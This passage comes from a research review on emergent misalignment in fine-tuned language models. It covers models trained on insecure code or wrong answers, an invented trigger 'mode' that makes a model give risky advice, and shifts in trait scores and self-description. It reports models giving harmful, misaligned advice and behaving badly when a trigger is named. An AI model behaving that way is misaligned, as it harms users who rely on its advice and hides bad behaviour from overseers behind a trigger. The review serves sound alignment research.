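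Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several collections of human data, including 5,039 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public software. The models became incoherent and misaligned at the same time, after only five to ten training steps. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

This doesn't look like emergent misalignment, because bad human data produced only slightly more misaligned answers than good human data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was also not very active. A model trained on harmless Python code also gave an answer that counted as misaligned. It suggested keeping a neighbour off the lawn by asking politely at first and eventually by urinating on the grass.

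Fine-tuning on wrong maths answers caused emergent misalignment when GPT-4o wrote the answers but not when people did. The answers also differed in intent, so we can't attribute the result to authorship alone. GPT-4o gave wrong answers on purpose, because the researchers had asked for them, while people who answer a maths question wrongly have usually just made a mistake, which is weak evidence of bad character.

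Phrasing seems to affect coherence. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in four of the datasets as little as possible, and many of the changes were hard to spot. Models trained on the rewritten replies were less incoherent and less misaligned. So machine phrasing doesn't make a model misaligned by itself, but it may let the model learn from the content of a text without becoming incoherent. Human phrasing is less probable under the model, so next-word training has to change the model more to fit the style. That could explain why the web pages damaged the Gemma models before their content had much effect, but nobody has tested this directly.

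The other possible explanation is that the answers are written in the assistant's voice. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain would not do.

An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues on an invented mode for AI misbehaviour supports the view that answers change a model's character more than documents do. After training on 300 million tokens of documents about the mode and some ordinary chat training, their model still gave no risky advice under normal prompts. Once it had also been trained on about 18,000 replies containing risky advice, naming the mode made it behave badly. Naming the mode had about as strong an effect in models whose documents had described a mode for talking about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. The models had learned to misbehave from the replies, and the documents mostly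 affected whether the bad behaviour spread to ordinary prompts.

To test whether the same holds for personality, a team could fine-tune models on the things extraverts write about, presented either as documents or as an assistant's replies, and either in the writers' own words or in a model's. If the replies changed a model's extraversion more than the documents did in both wordings, voice would be the better explanation. If the wording mattered more, the problem with student essays might be partly that they don't sound like a chatbot.

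### What happens to trait scores?

O'Brien and colleagues gave their model the TRAIT test after training it on risky advice. Under an ordinary prompt, it scored low on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. When the prompt named the mode, all three scores rose almost to the top of the scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness hardly changed. Except for openness, the direction of each trait's change was the same in all five versions of the model, which had learned from the same advice written in different styles.

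Some of this is unsurprising, since a model that gives harmful advice will probably also choose the cruel options in TRAIT's psychopathy questions. The change in extraversion is harder to predict from the training text, and suggests that the model learned more than a habit of giving bad advice. But the comparison is between two prompts for the same trained model, so it doesn't show how far training moved the model from its original scores, or whether training on harmless advice in the same mode would have moved them too.

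### Does the model describe itself as bad?

Weckauff and colleagues found that whether a Qwen model trained on harmful answers describes itself as harmful depends on the subject of those answers. The same was true of Llama 3.1 70B. It chose the description of a harmful AI system 76–95% of the time after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, but chose the description of a well-behaved one 86–99% of the time after training on insecure code or bad legal or security advice.

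The researchers also showed each Qwen model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The one trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14%.

The model may have scored this way because it picked the harmless answer each time, not because it failed to recognise its own writing. Each choice was between a harmful answer and a harmless one, so a model that always picked the harmless one would score 100% on its harmless answers and 0% on its harmful ones without recognising anything. The test therefore mostly confirms that these models describe themselves as harmless.

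When the models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), even those that identified with the well-behaved system scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. So the training had changed their self-description a little, but the change was visible only on the graded scale, not when they chose between two descriptions. An early analysis of the models' internal activity also found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment vary along nearly independent directions, which may help explain the mismatch between them.

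### Characters that come apart

Harmful training can also damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made its answers to a Big Five questionnaire less consistent. The training also moved the average answers of the model's 100 characters 88% further apart. The model was using the ends of the scale far more often, which turned mild differences between characters into extreme ones, so the wider spread doesn't show that the characters had become more distinct.

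The same happened in four large models on a questionnaire about moral values, with answers from 0 to 5. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. The kind of inconsistency differed, though. GPT-4o answered each question ten times as each character. Its answers were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after training on insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before either training.

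The models had not simply become worse at following instructions. On a simple task of looking up numbers in a table and replying in the same format, GPT-4o got all 300 answers right after both kinds of training. Its score on a general knowledge exam showed no statistically detectable drop either.

The researchers compared the internal states that 1,000 different characters produced in one of the models, Qwen3-235B. After training on insecure code, the differences between characters in the final layer were spread over about 10% fewer dimensions than in the original model. A shift towards one malicious character wouldn't necessarily reduce this number, so the researchers argue that the model had partly lost the ability to tell characters apart. They trained only one model of each kind, and the change in the number of dimensions was small in most layers.

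Fine-tuning for personality could run into the same problem. A model may score high on extraversion because it has become more outgoing, or because it now answers everything in extremes. Asking it to play several characters would help distinguish the two.

### From harmful answers to everyday writing

Bad advice is better suited than ordinary text to changing a model's character because it is more consistent and more extreme. Every reply in a set of bad medical advice suggests the same kind of writer, and even one reply that tells someone never to see a doctor is strong evidence of the writer's character. Student essays contain fainter and more mixed signs of personality.

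Wang and colleagues measured how much consistency matters by mixing good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. With health advice, GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it took 75%, and even then the misalignment was mild. So bad examples don't have to be a majority, but they do have to be a substantial share, even when each one is deliberately wrong. Personality cues in essays are weaker than deliberately wrong answers, which makes a broad change less likely, though the thresholds for misalignment may not apply to the Big Five.

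A small effect might still be visible inside the model. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, well before GPT-4o gave any misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues found something similar with human text. When they trained models on the 1,000 unedited web pages that most activated a given feature, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. They don't report comparable figures for random pages, so part of the increase may come from training on any web text. Nobody seems to have tested whether student essays change a model internally without changing its questionnaire answers.

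The experiment on popular tweets appears to contradict the result for web pages, because Llama's psychopathy score rose sharply after training on human posts with no questions attached. But the two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Tweets | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the human text | Raw text for continued pretraining | The assistant's reply to a question |
| Training afterwards | A short round of instruction training | None |
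| Test | Multiple-choice questions about situations | Open-ended questions |
| Effect of the comparison text | Long, unpopular tweets also raised psychopathy | Random pages also made models incoherent |

The extra instruction training may be the most important difference, because the models trained on web pages did not get this training, which might have restored their ability to answer questions. Multiple-choice questions also hide incoherence, because a model that writes incoherently can still pick an option.

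The tweets therefore show that human documents can change a test score, at least in one model, but not that Llama had become a malicious character. Each team could run the other's test. The tweet-trained Llama could answer the open-ended questions, and the models trained on web pages could take TRAIT after a round of instruction training. If the tweet-trained Llama wrote hostile answers to the open-ended questions more often than the copy trained on the comparison tweets, that would be much stronger evidence that ordinary human text can change a model's character.
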